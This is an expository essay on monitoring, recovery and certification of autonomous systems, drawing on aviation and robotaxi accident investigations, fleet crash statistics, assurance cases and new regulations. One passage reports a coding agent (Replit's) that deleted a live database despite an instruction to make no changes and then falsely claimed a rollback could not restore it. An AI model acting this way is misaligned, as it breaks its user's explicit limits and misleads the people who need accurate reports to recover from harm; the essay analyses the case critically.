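Idempotency keys work only if the outside service supports them. A more general remedy is a log of effects that the harness keeps outside the checkpoint. The harness writes an entry before it sends a request and completes the entry when the answer arrives. After a restore, it looks up each action that the agent proposes:

- If there is no entry, the harness can send the request.
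- If the entry is complete, the harness gives the agent the recorded result and sends nothing.
- If the entry has no result, the harness asks the service whether the action took place.

In the refund example, the harness would find an entry without a result and query the bank, whose records would show that the customer already has the money. If a service can't be queried, a person has to decide whether a possible duplicate is worse than a possible omission. Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which effects have already left the system, so a restored agent can't make this check.

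The log prevents duplicates but doesn't correct an action that was wrong. For that, the agent needs a compensating action, such as charging back a mistaken refund or rebooking a cancelled seat. This rarely restores the original situation exactly. The customer may have spent the money, the seat may be gone, and if an e-mail disclosed a private address, the agent can only apologize. A compensating action can also fail or run twice, so it needs its own entry in the log. Where no adequate compensation exists, it is better to check the action beforehand, as ContrAgent does, or to leave irreversible steps until last.

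Neither remedy stops the agent from making the same mistake again after a rewind. How much a retry helps depends on the agent's consistency as well as its accuracy. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and the harness detects each failure and allows one more attempt. If the attempts are independent, 99% of tasks succeed. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks stays at 90%, however often it rewinds. To succeed on those tasks, it needs information that it did not have the first time.

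The harness can keep what the agent learned from a failed attempt by storing a short note outside the checkpoint, such as "the address search returned no match for this customer", and showing it to the agent after the rewind. The agent then returns to its earlier state knowing that one approach has failed. But if the agent writes "the customer does not exist" when the search had timed out, the note preserves a false belief that the rewind would have removed. The note should therefore quote what the tool returned and name the source, and the agent should treat its own explanation of the failure as a guess until it has checked it.

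## What accident and service records show

Accident records show which faults arise in service, whereas researchers who test monitors and fallbacks choose which faults to inject. A detailed investigation can show whether the system failed to keep its decisions consistent, detect a violation, diagnose it or recover from it.

### A faulty sensor returns to use

The Boeing 777 that pitched up near Perth on 1 August 2005 had six accelerometers in its air data and inertial reference unit. Rushby attributes the upset to a restart with two of them faulty, one more than the software allowed for. The official investigation, ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, gives a different sequence:

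1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers output zero, but this one could still produce high readings. The unit stopped using it, and the aircraft stored a record of the failure.
2. The unit restarted every time someone switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on. The start-up software did not check the stored record, so after a restart it no longer treated accelerometer 5 as faulty.
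3. On the day of the incident, accelerometer 6 failed in flight. The software excluded it and began using accelerometer 5 again.

Only one accelerometer had failed before the restart, and the unit had diagnosed it correctly. The failure was in recovery, because the restart discarded that diagnosis. Checking the stored record at start-up would probably have been enough to catch this, although Rushby thought that direct monitoring would not have been feasible.

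The false accelerations began at 17:03:11, as the aircraft climbed through 36,571 feet, and the unit labelled them valid. Within a minute the aircraft had pitched up to almost 18 degrees, climbed to 41,480 feet and slowed from 271 to 158 knots. The displays showed that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The captain disconnected the autopilot, but the automatic throttle stayed armed and added thrust. When the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot, the aircraft pitched up again and climbed another 2,000 feet. They flew back to Perth by hand and landed 35 minutes after the upset began.

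The primary flight computer reduced the severity of the upset by comparing the accelerations reported by the unit with those from a separate backup unit. Boeing had kept this comparison even though analysis and tests during development had indicated that the false outputs it guarded against could not occur.

No certification test had combined a high-reading failure, a restart and a second failure, and service experience had given no warning. Four other units of this type had suffered two accelerometer failures without any reported false output, but only because their failed sensors did not produce such high readings. Those four cases therefore did not show that the unit tolerated double failures.

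The unit's fault tolerance also helped to hide the problem. The unit worked so well with a failed part that the airline did not have to replace the part, and the aircraft flew with accelerometer 5 broken for four years. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) uses this flight to examine how redundancy can conceal failures. The manufacturer tested its corrected software by making several parts fail and then switching the power off and on.

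Redundant units do not help if the computers that use their data accept wrong values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes an Airbus A330 with three redundant units supplying flight data. On 7 October 2008, one of them began sending false spikes in its data. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

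### A healthy score without working outputs

The Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in 2005 had two fuel computers. Each calculated its own health level, and the one with the higher level took control. According to the *Report on the incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, automatic fuel transfers stopped at 19:34 UTC because the controlling computer's outputs had failed. That computer kept control, probably because the other had a lower health level.

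Almost eight hours later, at 03:28, engine 1 lost power with more than 25,000 kg of fuel still on board. Engine 4 began to fail a few minutes after that, but recovered when the captain opened the valves connecting the engines' fuel supplies. The crew declared an emergency at 03:48 and landed in Amsterdam at 04:10.

The rule for choosing between the computers failed first, because it left in charge a computer that could not send commands. Detection then failed too. A separate device generated a low-fuel signal, but the warning computer ignored it because the fuel computer that was not in charge was still reporting fuel quantities. *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007), the full investigation, found that the pilots had opened the fuel display six times after transfers stopped, never for more than about 12 seconds. They expected an amber symbol if anything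 was wrong.

False alarms had taught crews to pay little attention to fault reports from these computers, which made the reports less useful for detecting real failures. Each computer contained two processors whose clocks were not synchronised, so the processors often disagreed and reported a fault. Pilots normally cleared the fault with a reset, and a notice had removed the need to log a single failure that a reset cleared. The crew had reset both computers before leaving Hong Kong. Shortly after take-off, one of them reported another fault, which a reset did not clear, but the crew were no more concerned than before.

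A monitor checking Rushby's requirement that the pumps activate at least once an hour would have raised an alarm at about 20:34, almost seven hours before engine 1 failed. The alarm would have needed its own route to the pilots, because the fuel computer's data outputs had also failed. The AAIB recommended that the low-fuel signal always trigger a warning, and that regulators require an independent low-fuel warning on large aircraft. European rules already required one on small aeroplanes and helicopters.

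Fuel began to move when the crew started a manual transfer, but the failed outputs also removed the arrows that normally show a transfer on the display. The pilots did not know the transfer was working and concluded that much of the fuel was unusable. A recovery procedure therefore needs a way to confirm that it has worked without relying on the failed component.

### A true reading treated as an error

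On 12 May 1997, American Airlines flight 903 levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. The pilots believed the automatic throttle was holding the Airbus A300 at 210 knots, but it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and its stall warning sounded. It rolled steeply to both sides and lost more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

During the upset, the display computers rejected the true roll rate, then reset and tested themselves. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the main screens were blank for two to three seconds. The pilots still had standby instruments for attitude, speed and altitude, but the first officer said the screens went blank "when the situation was at its gravest".

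The NTSB (1997) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed, followed by poor stall recovery. The reset did not cause the upset, but it made recovery harder. The detection rule wrongly treated an extreme value as an impossible one, and the reset that followed removed good information when the pilots needed it most.

Airbus had received no earlier report of such a reset during an upset, so years of normal service had not exposed the problem. The delivery vehicle's monitor could have the same weakness. If it rejected any deceleration above 5 m/s², the most the brakes can produce, it would discard correct readings during a collision. It could instead mark those readings as doubtful and compare them with another sensor's.

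### Changing classifications in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 110 m away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did next:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted position or path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle | outside the test vehicle's path |
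| 5.2 | 72 km/h | unknown object | stationary, outside the path |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | stationary, outside the path |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | alternates between vehicle and unknown | stationary or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | stationary, outside the path |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
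| 1.5 | 70 km/h | unknown object | stationary, partly in the path |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | fully in the path |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its previous positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the object's classification changed. As a result, it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and once it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for more than a moment, it predicted that she would follow the lane.

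In this failure, successive decisions within one run were inconsistent. The system reported no sensor or software failure, and a monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected nothing. A monitor could have checked that an object's track continued when its label changed, or raised an alarm when the label kept changing.

Recovery failed too. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the human operator when the delay began, and the vehicle travelled almost 19 m before it ended. By then, full automatic braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software only started to slow the vehicle gradually and sounded an alert. The vehicle hit the woman at 63 km/h.

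Earlier braking would have reduced the vehicle's speed at impact even when it was too late to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s². Had it done so from 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle would have reached the woman at about 28 km/h, ignoring the time that brakes take to respond. But the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

The operator was the intended fallback but had been streaming a television show and looked down until about a second before impact. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had reduced the number of operators from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB found that the reduction removed a safeguard and that Uber rarely checked whether operators followed its procedures.

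Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to brake as hard as allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the revised version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers about 80 m in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop with gentle braking of 2.5 m/s². The estimate is plausible, but it comes from Uber, whose engineers already knew about the accident when they revised the software.

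### A harmful pull-over in San Francisco

The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023 began when a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian, who was then thrown into the path of a driverless taxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds from the taxi's impact:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | Predicted paths suggest that the other car may hit the pedestrian, but the taxi's software does not consider a collision |
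| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The taxi's continuous tracking of the pedestrian ends |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
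| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the taxi begins to slow |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops again, having dragged the pedestrian about 6 m |

The taxi would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. It braked half a second later, although its software had tracked the pedestrian until the other car hit them. It braked because something was in the road ahead, and by then it no longer had a reliable track of a person.

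The taxi's software then misdiagnosed the collision. The pedestrian was so close that the taxi's body blocked much of the lidar's view, and the collision software relied on tracking from just before the impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had misjudged the woman's location, the part of the taxi that hit her and the taxi's own position.

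These errors mattered because the response depended on the diagnosis. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software used factors such as the point of impact and apparent severity to decide whether the taxi should stay put or pull over. A taxi that had hit someone head-on should have stayed where it was.

Before moving, the taxi needed good evidence that nobody was underneath, and it had none. As Rushby's argument about diagnosis implies, it did not need to establish exactly what had happened. Koopman argues that any movement should at least have required a remote worker's approval. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, by which time the taxi was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked the lane for a few more seconds.

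A different monitor limited the harm by making the taxi stop early. It detected that a wheel was slipping but did not identify the trapped pedestrian as the cause. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 m. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so every component may have worked as designed, but the design did not cover a person under the vehicle.

### Many requests for help at once

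On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of these requests had created a backlog. Some taxis waited in the road and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

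The vehicles had detected the unusual situation and had a suitable rule for it, but recovery failed because it depended on a shared resource. For example, suppose 1,000 vehicles share 20 remote workers, and each request takes one minute. If each vehicle asks for help once every ten hours, there are about 100 requests an hour, which is less than two workers' worth of work. If a power cut makes each vehicle ask again after every ten minutes of driving, the workers can answer only 20 vehicles a minute. Each vehicle then gets one answer every 50 minutes and spends about 39 of those minutes waiting.

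A safety case that multiplies one vehicle's chance of needing help by the size of the fleet does not account for this, because it treats requests as independent. Certifiers could ask for a test in which the whole fleet meets the same problem at once. Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for help, but it also shifts more of the decision from a person to the software.

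### A false statement about recovery

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

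The first failure was in prevention, because the agent had access that allowed it to break a written instruction. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which is a stronger protection than another instruction. The second failure was in diagnosis. If Lemkin had believed the agent's statement about the rollback, a recoverable loss could have become permanent. The surrounding software can check whether a backup exists, so the answer should come from the backup system, not from text the model generates.

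This case is less well documented than the aircraft and road accidents. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and the company's response, and no independent investigator has published a timed record of the agent's commands.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Individual accidents show how a mechanism can fail, but not how often. To measure frequency, researchers compare the number of crashes with the distance a fleet has driven. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo analyzed 56.7 million miles that the company's vehicles drove without a human driver up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used police records to compare the vehicles' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. They adjusted for the streets where Waymo drove most and for injury crashes that people had not reported to the police.

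Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because few of these crashes occurred. For collisions between vehicles at junctions in which anyone was injured, the reduction was 96%, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

These results are strong evidence that the fleet crashed less than human drivers in those places. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the vehicles' crash reports are public, so others can repeat the comparison. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because the distance is about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need to drive.

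A certifier can learn little about integrity mechanisms from a low crash rate. Suppose one fleet has 100 dangerous violations per million miles and recovers from 99% of them, while another has two and recovers from half. Both have one crash per million miles. If a software update makes each recovery system fail on one additional violation in every hundred, the first fleet's crash rate doubles, while the second fleet's rises by only 2%. The crash rate combines how often violations occur with how often recovery succeeds, so a certifier needs to know each separately.

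Crash counts can also miss the consequences of a failed recovery. The San Francisco collision would count as one injury crash whether or not the taxi had then dragged the pedestrian. The vehicles that blocked streets during the power cut would appear in the count only if something hit them.

### Gaps in the record

Companies have an interest in what becomes public about their accidents. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly, Cruise says, because the company had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after a crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Legal reporting duties reduce this problem, but regulators also rely on what other people notice. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports filed under its rules and two further public reports of vehicles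 moving too close to people on crossings.

Even willing investigators may lack the data to reconstruct a failure. The 777's cockpit recorder kept running after landing and overwrote its recording of the upset, leaving only the last five minutes of the flight. On the A340, the flight recorder sampled the fuel computers' fault status only once every four seconds, and each computer stored only its last eight faults. Bench tests found nothing wrong with either computer. Investigators had to infer part of the sequence, so they could say only that the second computer's health level "may" have prevented it from taking over.

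The number of events is usually too small to estimate a rate. By the 3/n rule, four double accelerometer failures without a false output would have been compatible with a failure rate of more than 50%. Detailed accident reports are still valuable because a single event proves that a sequence is possible. The tests of the corrected 777 software, for example, included the combination of failures and restarts that the original tests had missed.

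Software changes make old records harder to use. An error in the 777's unit had been present in every software version, but other functions in version 3 suppressed its effect. Version 4 removed that protection, so evidence from version 3 would have been misleading about version 4. Updates can also fix problems. NHTSA closed an earlier inquiry into unexpected hard braking by Cruise vehicles after a recall and software updates, partly because the company's data showed fewer incidents. But a regulator that accepts such data also needs to check that the vehicles have not become slower to brake for real dangers.

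A software update may not fix a problem the first time. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because vehicles had passed stopped school buses, and Austin's school district reported further cases after the company had made changes. Miles driven before an update are weak evidence about the new version unless engineers can show that the relevant behaviour stayed the same.

The largest gap in the records is successful recoveries. When a fallback stops a vehicle safely or a rollback restores a file, usually nobody investigates or publishes a record. Five published failures could come from ten recovery attempts or ten thousand, which would mean very different failure rates. The A340's operator had stopped requiring pilots to log a single fuel computer failure that a reset cleared, although those resets were the best available sign of how often the computers disagreed. To estimate a recovery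 mechanism's reliability, a certifier needs the operator's log of every activation, including false alarms and uneventful stops, and the software version running at the time.

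## How certifiers combine the evidence

An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence and states which claim each one supports. A log of fallback activations shows how often the delivery vehicle has recovered from a violation, but not why the next recovery should succeed. A proof about the fallback gives a reason if the brakes are as strong as the proof assumes, which only physical tests can establish.

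### A case for the delivery vehicle

The top claim might be that the vehicle causes less than one death per ten million hours of driving on the streets of one town, by day, in dry weather or light rain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) mentions this rate as a possible target for driverless vehicles, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the risk is no higher than with comparable human-driven vehicles.

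Four sub-claims could support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Perception reports every obstacle in the vehicle's path at 30.7 m or more | simulation, checked against track tests |
| After such a report the vehicle stops in time, even if the planner misbehaves | proof about the monitor and fallback, brake tests |
| If a sensor or the brakes deteriorate, the vehicle notices and stops safely | experiments with injected faults |
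| The vehicle stays within its approved conditions and runs only approved software | operator's logs, service data, update records |

The evidence in one row often depends on evidence from elsewhere. The proof about stopping assumes the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s², which brake tests have to confirm, and the simulation needs figures from real streets on how often pedestrians step out. Different companies may also be responsible for different rows. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that the manufacturer submit a safety case for the vehicle and the operator submit another for its deployment.

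A reviewer should check whether the sub-claims, if all true, guarantee the top claim. These four don't. If the vehicle brakes hard for a shadow, a motorcyclist could run into the back of it and die, even though every sub-claim holds. The developer therefore needs a fifth sub-claim about unnecessary braking. The EU regulation requires a related test, in which the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

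Another doubt is harder to resolve. The camera and the radar may both miss the same pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the vehicle's path once every 100 hours, and one in ten of the collisions that follow a joint miss is fatal. Even if nothing else ever caused a death, the sensors could jointly miss at most this share of pedestrians:

10⁻⁷ / (10⁻² × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴

Two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million if their misses are independent, but one time in a thousand if their misses always coincide. The limit is one in 10,000, so the top claim could be true or false by a factor of ten or more, and testing each sensor alone cannot show which. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 representative encounters without a joint miss would show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is within the limit.

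### Deductive arguments and Toulmin's model

Toulmin's model of argument has six elements. In an argument about the delivery vehicle's brakes, they might be:

- Claim: the brakes will stop the vehicle within 22.5 m.
- Grounds: they did so in 300 track tests.
- Warrant: brakes that pass such tests perform similarly in service.
- Backing: the manufacturer has years of experience with this brake design.
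- Qualifier: "presumably".
- Rebuttal: unless the road is icy.

Rushby points out that the claim, grounds and warrant correspond to the claim, evidence and argument of an assurance case. The other three elements have no direct counterpart, and Rushby would turn them into explicit assumptions or separate branches of the argument. For example, "unless the road is icy" becomes the assumption that the road is not icy. Engineers can then ask what evidence supports the assumption, what could make it false, and what would happen if it were false.

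The deductive form makes gaps easier to find. The motorcyclist's death refutes the inference from the original four sub-claims, but it might not refute an argument that the vehicle is "presumably" safe, because that argument allows for exceptions. However, Toulmin's model includes a place for objections, while a deductive case can look complete simply because nobody wrote an objection down.

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby presented in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), keeps the deductive form and adds a way to record doubts. Anyone reviewing the case can attach a "defeater", a stated reason why a claim or a step in the argument may be wrong. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or record it as a residual doubt and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. Refuted defeaters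 stay in the record, so later reviewers can see which objections the developer considered and judge the answers. The goal is to challenge the case so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

To reduce the joint misses, the developer might add a lidar, or exclude the hours of low sun if tests show that both sensors do badly then. If neither is enough, the developer records the remaining doubt in the case with an estimate of its size, and the certifier decides whether to accept it.

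Under Assurance 2.0, certifiers also assess how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its alternatives. One measure is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose 10,000 encounters pass without a joint miss. If the true rate of joint misses were at the limit of one in 10,000, the chance of this record would be 37%. If the rate were one in 1,000, as it would be if the sensors always failed together, the chance would be about 0.005%, some 8,000 times lower. But at twice the limit, the chance would still be 14%, only 2.7 times lower. The record therefore nearly rules out sensors that always fail together, but it gives little reason to believe that the vehicle meets its target.

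### Whether assurance cases catch errors

There is little hard evidence on whether assurance cases work. For NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed about a dozen practitioners in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They identified seven claimed benefits, but much of the support for them came from experience rather than controlled comparisons. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments, so writing an argument out does not guarantee that it is sound. Writing the arguments out may have made the faults easier to find, but the 2006 study did not test that.

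The best-known failure of a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway. Assurance 2.0's defeaters are meant to counter this habit of looking only for confirmation, but they depend on reviewers having the time and independence to raise them.

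The older approach has no stronger basis. Rushby cites an examination of DO-178B, the guideline for airborne software, that found no clear link between many of the documents the guideline requires and the properties people want an aircraft to have. Researchers could test assurance cases directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could plant known errors in a design, give one group of reviewers an assurance case and another group the same evidence without the argument, and count the errors each group finds.

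### Approval that continues in service

A certifier normally examines a system in its final form. In 2008, Rushby observed that developers increasingly settle the configuration only when they integrate or load the software, or even while it runs, and that adaptive systems keep changing after that. "Runtime certification" is the proposal to leave some assumptions in the assurance case open at approval and have monitors check them in service.

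Suppose the delivery vehicle tests its brakes at walking pace every morning. The certificate could allow 15 m/s on days when the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², a lower speed when they are somewhat weaker, and no driving when the deceleration is below a set limit. The certifier approves the rule and the test in advance, and the vehicle's computer runs the test and applies the rule each day. This resembles the conditional certificates for trucks that drive in a platoon.

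Rushby wants monitors to supplement proofs and tests, not replace them. Rushby argues that these traditional methods already work well under expected conditions, so much of the remaining danger lies in conditions nobody anticipated, such as severe structural damage to an aircraft. A monitor can help to recognise such a situation and then check that an improvised recovery does not break an essential safety rule. If a program derives the recovery from a formal model, certifiers can concentrate on checking the model instead of testing every manoeuvre the program might produce.

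Rueß (2022) argues in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that learning systems extend the problem. Current safety practice covers deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings and usually relies on a person to take over. Rueß describes a robotic copilot that may have to relearn mid-flight how to fly a badly damaged aircraft, with no chance of an orderly handover to the human pilot. Nobody can test the relearned controller before take-off, because it does not exist yet. Rueß therefore wants analysis and assurance to continue for as long as the system changes.

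The need is real, but Rueß presents it as a research challenge. How difficult it is depends on how fast the system changes. Developers who retrain the delivery vehicle's perception network every month have time to repeat its tests before each release. But no authority can review a controller that an aircraft has just learned in flight. The only evidence available at that moment comes from monitors that the certifier approved earlier.

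A serious objection to runtime certification is that a monitor can report a broken assumption only after deployment, when people are already exposed to the danger. Rushby replies that a broken assumption is usually an early warning, because it often comes before any harm and may not matter in the current situation. The assumption would also fail without the monitor, but nobody would know.

This reply works for the brakes, because the morning test finds the weakness before the vehicle enters traffic. It also works for a gradual loss of detection range if the fallback can still stop the vehicle in time. But it fails for joint misses, because no monitor on the vehicle can report a pedestrian whom neither sensor detects. If a certifier left the assumption about these misses open at approval, it would have to learn from collisions whether the assumption holds. A certifier should therefore leave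 an assumption to be checked in service only if a monitor can detect its failure early enough for a tested fallback to act.

### What approval now requires

Regulators have adopted much of this thinking. The UN rules of 24 June 2026 have two matching versions, Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and a global technical regulation under a 1998 one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the global version's main requirements as a safety management system, a safety case, three kinds of testing, and monitoring after deployment. China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, is a voluntary standard for autonomous products. Aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more detailed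 specifications for public comment in November 2025.

| | Evidence | Who judges | Fallback | In service | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | safety case, audited management, virtual, track and road tests | approval authority, or national regulator under the 1998 agreement | stable stop, method left open | continuous monitoring, reports of serious events | approval rules for software on vehicles already sold |
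| EU 2022/1426 | safety analysis, audited management, physical tests | national approval authority or its technical service | stop in the safest possible place | event log in the vehicle, incident reports | identified versions, audited update process |
| China GB 44721 | simulation, test-site and road tests | industry ministry, which controls market access | automatic manoeuvre if a driver fails to take over | safety assurance throughout the product's life | separate standard, GB 44496-2024 |
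| UL 4600 | safety case | developer's own audit and an independent assessor | developer argues that it is adequate | indicators tied to claims in the case | developer reassesses the affected parts of the case |
| EASA guidance | records of data, training and verification | EASA | people keep authority over the system | recorded data for continuing safety assessment | covers models that stop learning before approval |

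#### Evidence and judges

Japan's representative told the UN forum that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure. This approach suits a technology that varies widely between manufacturers, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how well the assessor can judge an argument.

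A lenient authority could affect every country in the 1958 agreement. Under that agreement, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks, The Straits Times reports. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, has no mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing the global rules into national law, in whole or in part, and must explain why in writing if they find they cannot.

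Under the EU regulation, assessors carry out spot checks to find out whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has built what it describes. They also simulate faults in individual units and watch how the vehicle reacts. The manufacturer must show that the system is no riskier than human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for each scenario stops a manufacturer from offsetting extra deaths among cyclists with fewer motorway crashes. Approval means the authority accepts the remaining risk, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

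China's standard builds on the UN draft with provisions that the country's representative called additional and more detailed. It covers vehicles that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and those that don't need anyone to take over within their approved conditions (Level 4). China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulations, field tests and road tests. The standard takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027 and for all types a year later.

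#### Fallback

Under draft UN guidance, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the rules do not specify how it should reach that state. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle performing a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. Within that limit, the delivery vehicle needs at least 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, compared with 22.5 m at full braking, so its fallback has to start braking earlier when the failure is not severe.

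In China, the driver is the fallback for a Level 3 car, and the car must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out the manoeuvre itself and be able to change lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs. EASA's guidance also relies on people, since it covers systems that assist or work alongside a crew. For unmanned aircraft, another option is the ASTM pattern, which uses a monitor and recovery functions.

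#### Monitoring and updates

The EU regulation would supply some of the records of successful recoveries that accident reports leave out. The vehicle must log every emergency manoeuvre, minimal risk manoeuvre and request to a remote operator, with the time, place, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The recommended storage of 2,500 entries is intended to cover six months, but a vehicle that logs 50 events a day would start overwriting them after 50 days. An operator that wants to estimate a recovery rate therefore has to copy the log regularly.

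The UN rules require continuous monitoring too, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the draft requires reports of "critical and significant occurrences". Both sets of rules deal mainly with individual vehicles. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a plan might have helped in San Francisco's power cut, when many driverless taxis needed remote help at once.

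UL 4600 ties monitoring most closely to the safety case. Developers choose indicators that show whether particular claims in the safety case remain true. For the delivery vehicle, one indicator could be the share of pedestrians the camera detects but the radar misses. A rise in that share would undermine the perception claim before anyone was hurt, although it would not directly reveal pedestrians missed by both sensors.

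Updates are the least settled part. In the EU, the manufacturer must identify each software version and follow an approved update process. Its safety management certificate lasts at most three years, and if it lapses, the authority may withdraw the vehicle's approval. For a system that keeps learning in service, the regulation requires the manufacturer to document the data processing, which is far less than the continuous assurance Rueß wants. The UN group has listed system updates and their thresholds for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). EASA's guidance avoids the difficulty by covering only models that have stopped learning. This keeps the evidence valid for longer but excludes the robotic copilot that relearns to fly.

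### Tests on public roads

In Eriksson's analysis, European rules respond to uncertainty about driverless vehicles in three ways. They limit where the vehicles may drive, require scenario tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of an examination of how each component works, and extend testing onto the road and into the period after sale. Eriksson regards the public as subjects of an experiment because this extended testing removes the boundary between testing and deployment.

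The experts China Daily cites also call China's first step towards conditional automated driving a "controlled experiment", but they mean it as praise, because it yields data for improving the technology and the standards. The two descriptions are compatible. Whether such an experiment is acceptable depends on how much harm it could do before someone stops it, and this is the main argument for deploying vehicles in stages.

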